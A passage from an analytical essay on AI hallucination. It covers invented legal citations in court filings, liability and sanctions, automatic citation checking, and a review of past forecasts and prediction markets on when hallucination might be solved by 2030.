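Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the ruling is an interim injunction. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June, though in a different context, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result. German law on the question therefore remains unsettled.

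If higher courts agree with the Munich court, companies will have a reason to check each generated answer against its sources before showing it. That would help catch claims that the linked pages do not support.

### Will penalties work faster than better models?

Three years of sanctions have not stopped lawyers from submitting AI hallucinations to courts. In 2023, Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to deter them, an assumption he later called naive. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Far more lawyers now use AI, so there might have been many more cases without sanctions, but sanctions clearly haven't offset the growth in use.

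They also can't reach most of the people involved. If every American lawyer had checked every citation, Charlotin's list would have about 39% fewer American cases. The remaining cases come almost entirely from people without a lawyer, who have no professional license to lose and often no access to a good legal database. Courts can fine them or dismiss their claims, but many won't have heard of the problem until it happens to them.

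UNC Law Library reports that one US state now requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The appeals court in *Fletcher* had considered an AI-specific certification rule but decided against it. A signature does little if the person signing does not check the citations, and the lawyers in *Mata* were already responsible for what they filed.

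Liability for AI companies could help everyone who uses their products, including people without a lawyer. But the Munich ruling protects companies' reputations, which an invented precedent usually doesn't harm, so a person who loses a case because of a chatbot's false citation would need a different legal claim.

Automatic citation checkers seem likely to reduce invented authorities faster than penalties or liability. A chatbot could look up every case before showing it, and a court could run the same check on each filing it receives. Charlotin already offers a checker, which according to TinyApps is free for three documents a month. Penalties would still matter, mainly because they would give lawyers a reason to use such tools and companies a reason to build them in.

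Web access alone is not enough to check citations reliably. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent in autumn 2026, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. A checker also needs a trustworthy database. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case on Charlotin's list, a lawyer cited a nonexistent decision that he had found through Bloomberg Law, a commercial service, and the judge declined to punish him.

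### What lookup can remove and what is part of law

Invented cases and false quotations make up 73% of the documented errors, according to LawDistrict. Software can find nearly all of these by searching a complete database, and nothing about law prevents courts and AI companies from making such searches routine by 2030.

The errors that remain after retrieval are harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues list and explain ten hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, and every court decision named in them is real. In several, the tool stated the opposite of the court's holding. In another, it presented a defendant's promise as the court's view. It also claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. These are failures of reading and legal knowledge. A lawyer who read the case would make fewer of them, and better models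 should too.

Legal databases flag overruled decisions, so AI tools can avoid some errors by looking up a case's status. But this check can miss an overruled rule when the tool cites a different case for it. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited another case that described *Casey*, and the database marked that case as good law because it hadn't been overturned. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving the user a citation to check, perhaps because the software suppressed flagged citations.

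In principle, AI tools can also handle differences between jurisdictions. Whether an employer must help a disabled employee with a difficult commute can depend on which US appeals court covers the area. A tool given the user's location can search the right court's decisions, but it must also detect when a rule from elsewhere applies.

Some legal questions have no settled answer, because courts disagree or no court has faced them yet. Better search can't find a settled answer to these questions, but a model can avoid hallucinating by describing the question as open and giving the arguments on each side. A good human lawyer couldn't give a definite answer either.

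If automatic lookup becomes routine, Charlotin's list may shrink quickly, because courts notice invented cases most easily. Misdescribed cases could continue at the same rate, mostly unrecorded, so a falling count would not by itself mean that filings had become accurate.

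## What do forecasters expect by 2030, and how did earlier forecasts fare?

Since 2023, technology executives have repeatedly predicted an end to hallucination, usually within three months to two years. Those deadlines have passed, so their predictions can be checked. Critics have mostly not set deadlines, which makes their forecasts harder to check.

### Altman and Bender in 2023

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event in New Delhi that the hallucination problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*). The same article quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, as saying that the problem "isn't fixable".

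Altman's deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. "Much better" has no threshold, but two questions on Metaculus, a site where users forecast future events, each set one. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) compared new products with GPT-4 at its release, had a deadline of 30 June 2025, and resolved No. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked for a date in *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual*, which resolved to 13 May 2024, six months earlier than users had expected. OpenAI therefore made a significant improvement well before Altman's deadline, but not a fivefold one.

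Altman's other claim was wrong, because hallucination did not fade from public discussion. In June 2025 Axios was still explaining why AI makes things up, and OpenAI published its own research on the causes later that year.

Bender's forecast has no end date, so it can never be proved right. A widely used product that almost never stated falsehoods would prove it wrong, but none had appeared by late 2026. She also predicted that better models would still fail, probably on obscure matters where readers are less likely to notice. That prediction has held up well, since models attach genuine references to unsupported claims. Her explanation has fared worse. She said that when a model's text is correct, it is correct "by chance", but some recent models decline to answer many of the questions they would get wrong, which would not happen by chance.

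Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate if it were "just a bigger version trained on more data" (GZERO Media, *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?*, 2023). GPT-5 did hallucinate, but OpenAI had also trained it to reason before answering, so it did not strictly meet Marcus's condition.

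### Other deadlines that passed

The boldest prediction is one that Marcus attributes to LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman. Marcus recalls that in 2023 Hoffman offered to bet any amount that hallucinations would disappear within three months, but refused a $100,000 bet, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). If Marcus remembers correctly, Hoffman's prediction was clearly wrong.

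Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Marcus offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

By that definition, Suleyman was arguably right about products with search by the end of 2025, and wrong about models without it. On SimpleQA in 2025, GPT-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrongly from memory, but no more than 5% with web search. Few people, though, would call one wrong answer in five "largely eliminated". Suleyman later moved to Microsoft and stopped naming a year for reliability. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI* reports that he expects consistent performance to take two more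 generations of models and up to 100 times more computing power.

Crovitz predicted that in 2024 models would "begin to stop" making things up. He argued that AI companies earn much of their money from customers who insist on accuracy. His company, NewsGuard, licenses ratings of news sources to Microsoft for its chatbot, so he had a commercial interest in AI companies using such ratings. Any improvement would satisfy "begin to stop", and by that standard he was right. But in his title he promised accuracy, and late in 2024 GPT-4o still answered most SimpleQA questions wrongly.

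In April 2024 Raza Habib told a conference that hallucination would be solved "within a year". According to Royle, Habib argued that base models are well calibrated but training on human preferences undoes this, so developers only need to preserve what the model has already learned. His forecast required the leading chatbots of April 2025 to state falsehoods very rarely or flag their doubts. But that month OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the older o1. Habib's diagnosis was more accurate than his timeline, since some later models did reduce their errors by declining questions they were unsure about.

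### "No longer hallucinating"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, first predicted that a solution to AI hallucination was several years away and would need more computing power (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*, November 2024). ITC.ua (2024) reports his standard for a solution, that people should be able to largely trust an answer without having to judge for themselves whether it is a hallucination.

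Little more than a year later, in February 2026, Huang told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". Taken literally, this was false, since Google's AI Overviews were wrong on 9% of SimpleQA's questions that month. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* suggests that he probably meant errors had become barely noticeable. Even in that sense, the claim fails his own earlier standard, because lawyers and doctors still had to check AI's answers. Huang also had an interest in sounding optimistic, since investors had just reacted badly to his biggest customers' spending plans.

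Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more careful claim in May 2025. Business Ghana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* quotes him as saying that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", although "in more surprising ways", and that "it really depends how you measure it". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he limited the claim to well-defined factual settings.

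To test Amodei's claim, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions and tools, and let both decline to answer. Most people know almost none of the answers to SimpleQA's questions. If they admitted this, they would make fewer errors than any leading model but give far fewer right answers. If they had to guess, they would do much worse than the models. In one of the medical comparisons described earlier, raters found hallucinations more often in AI notes than in physicians' notes. The claim is therefore unproven, but Amodei was right that the answer depends on the measurement.

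### What crowds of forecasters expected

Averaging many people's estimates often cancels out individual mistakes, but it did not help with the fivefold question. In December 2024, six months before the deadline, Metaculus users gave Yes a probability of 80%, and the answer turned out to be No. The site scores a forecast at 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a constant 50% scores 0. The crowd scored −85.7 over the life of the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 72% Yes.

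Manifold is a play-money prediction market where users trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Two of its markets, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* and *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, have the same creator and nearly the same rules. A much smaller market, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems*, copies a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

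| Question | Site | Date | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 by June 2025 | Metaculus | December 2024 | 80% | 47 |
| | Metaculus | Final value | 10% | 65 |
| Fixed by the end of 2025 | Manifold | June 2025 | 5% | 687 |
| | Manifold | November 2025 | 8% | 708 |
| Fixed by the end of 2028 | Manifold | November 2024 | 58% | 224 |
| | Manifold | April 2025 | 49% | 232 |
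| | Manifold | December 2025 | 45% | 239 |
| | Manifold | February 2026 | 40% | 251 |
| Still regular in January 2027 | Manifold | April 2025 | 61% | 6 |
| Still regular in January 2030 | Manifold | April 2025 | 42% | 6 |

Most of the fall from 58% to 40% could reflect the passing of time rather than growing pessimism. In November 2024, traders saw a 42% chance that no fix would come in the remaining 49 months. If the chance of a fix was the same every month, the chance of no fix in the 34 months left in February 2026 was 0.42^(34/49), or 55%. The price would then have dropped to 45% even if traders had learned nothing new.

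The price also depends on how traders expect the person who decides the result to judge it. The creator of the "fixed problem" markets said he would use his own judgment unless somebody proposed a clear metric, and that GPT-4's hallucinations were already a medium-to-small problem. One trader replied that he would switch to Yes because he expected enough progress by 2028 to satisfy the creator.

### Carlini's question for 2027 and 2030

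In November 2024, Carlini published about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* and asked readers to state how sure they were of their answers. An "AI system" may use the internet, a calculator or any other tool, as long as no human helps. The hallucination question counts invented citations but not ordinary mistakes, and "regularly" means often enough that "it matters". Carlini would settle the question with good benchmarks if there were any, and otherwise by whether researchers still saw a problem.

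This definition is narrower than the one used in most tests. Under it, a chatbot hallucinates if it makes up a court decision, but misstating a real one is just a mistake. Web search removes invented references much faster than misreadings, so the best systems could pass Carlini's test even if many of their cited claims were still unsupported.

The copied market offers little guidance. Prices of 61% for January 2027 and 42% for January 2030 imply a 69% chance (42/61) that regular hallucination at the first date would continue to the second, assuming that a problem fixed by 2027 stays fixed. But the six traders had bet only 54 units of play money in total, and the site was offering newcomers 1,000 units each, so one person could easily have moved both prices.

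Carlini also found that his readers were overconfident. For numerical questions, he had asked each reader for a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) reports similar overconfidence on all the questions, among both enthusiasts and skeptics.

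### What researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report in March 2025. Around 60% disagreed "that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved" (AAAI, 2025).

This is weaker evidence about 2030 than it may appear. "Soon" has no date, so someone who expected a solution in 2029 could have agreed or disagreed. The statement also combines two problems, and 59% of respondents thought that trustworthiness, as currently formulated, was ill-defined. The survey had 475 participants in total, but they could skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example. If a similar share responded to this statement, the 60% represents about 160 people.

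Model accuracy also changed quickly. The AAAI report described factuality as "far from solved", citing as evidence that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly in December 2024. By August 2025, GPT-5-thinking answered more than half correctly, even without search.

Some of the report's contributors discussed the subject again in July 2026. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, introduces a conversation between Oren Etzioni, Henry Kautz and Kush Varshney, and says that preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem". The announcement lists remedies, including retrieval and checking outputs, but gives no date by which they might succeed.

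### One system, three verdicts

Small differences in wording can produce very different forecasts. In May 2025, Manifold's *How Will the LLM Hallucination Problem Be Solved?* gave "It won't be" a 53% chance for most applications by 2028. Other markets listed on the same page gave a 60% chance that a model would score above 90% on SimpleQA before 2026 and a 10% chance that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated" by 2025. A market on whether made-up facts would fall below 1% "on specific corpora before 2025" still showed 41% months after that deadline, presumably because traders could not tell which collections of text counted.

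Even perfect knowledge of a system may not settle such a question. For example, an assistant released in January 2030 might get eight of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, inventing one answer and misreading real sources in the other seven. In this hypothetical, the original GPT-4 got 200 of the same questions wrong, and someone has posted a prompt online that reliably makes the new assistant invent a book.

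| Criteria | What the judge finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 | 96% fewer | Fixed |
| No prompt that the judge can copy produces a hallucination | The posted prompt works | Not fixed |
| Carlini's test: no inventions often enough to matter | One invention per 1,000 questions | Depends on the use |

The creator of the "fixed problem" markets suggested the top two criteria in reply to traders' questions. He said that the whole product counts, including web search. The assistant would fail under a 99% threshold, which he also discussed. Carlini's test leaves most to the judge's discretion. Someone who asks ten questions a week would encounter a fabrication about once every two years, while a hospital that asks 100,000 questions a year would encounter about 100 a year.

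### Three ways to make a forecast

Forecasters can extend the trend in a benchmark, but the result depends on which curve and model they choose. On AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model answered 39% of questions wrongly in November 2025 and 24% in September 2026. A straight line through those points reaches zero around the end of 2027. If the rate instead keeps falling by the same proportion, it will be about 3% in January 2030. For the model with the best net score, the share of wrong answers fell from about 31% to 5% in a year, although the test changed during that time. If that share keeps falling by the same proportion each year, it will be below 0.02% by 2030.

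None of these calculations accounts for the limits on further progress. Faulty test questions can make even a perfect model look wrong, and people will ask models in 2030 questions that no current test includes. Extrapolation is therefore most useful for predicting results on a fixed set of questions over a year or two.

Past promises give reason for more caution. On a plain reading, the deadlines set by Hoffman, Altman, Suleyman, Habib and Crovitz all passed without a solution. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record, would give the next such promise a one-in-seven chance of being met.

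That figure is too precise for the evidence. The five forecasts were made during the same few years of excitement, so they are hardly independent, and journalists remember spectacular failures better than modest successes. O'Brien also quotes Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, who doubted that models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep getting better. He was right, but few people cite him. The Metaculus question about a significant improvement also resolved earlier than expected. People who promised a complete solution within two years were too early, but that does not help much in judging a deadline four or five years away.

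Finally, a forecaster can reason from how the models work. Bender and Habib both did this and reached opposite conclusions. Bender started from the fact that models choose likely words, and Habib from the fact that base models can be well calibrated. But Bender's argument gives no error rate, and rates have since fallen a great deal in models that still choose likely words. Habib's argument left out the tests that reward guessing. Crovitz argued from customers' demand for accuracy, which was real but competed with the demand for confident answers and high benchmark scores. The proofs are also limited, since they apply only to certain kinds of model and give no date for any product. Such arguments are better at predicting which errors will remain than how many, as Bender's remark about obscure failures shows.

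### Questions that would resolve cleanly

A good question fixes the system, the material, the judges and the threshold in advance. Here are three that could be settled in 2030.

*In January 2030, will any AI product on general sale answer at least 900 of 1,000 new questions correctly and no more than 10 wrongly?* A library could collect the questions from its readers in late 2029, confirm each answer in two documents, and discard disputed questions. Each product would take the test once with its normal settings, including search, and start a new conversation for every question. Outdated answers would count as wrong, but "I don't know" would not. The threshold has to be a count so that everyone can agree on whether a product passed, because no test can measure the true error rate exactly. A product with a true error rate of 1% would make more than 10 errors about 42% of the time.

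*Will the linked pages fully support at least 950 of 1,000 linked claims made by the three most popular chatbots in January 2030?* The organizers would name the source of the popularity ranking beforehand. Two people would read each page, a third would settle disagreements, and a missing page would count as no support. In February 2026, linked pages fully supported only 44% of the correct answers in Google's AI Overviews.

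*On 1 July 2030, will Charlotin's list contain fewer than 900 court decisions dated 2029?* The threshold is about half the number he was adding per year in 2026. The question is void if the list has closed or changed its rules. It is easy to settle and needs no new test, but someone who correctly expected error rates to fall could still answer it wrongly, because the count also depends on how many people use AI.
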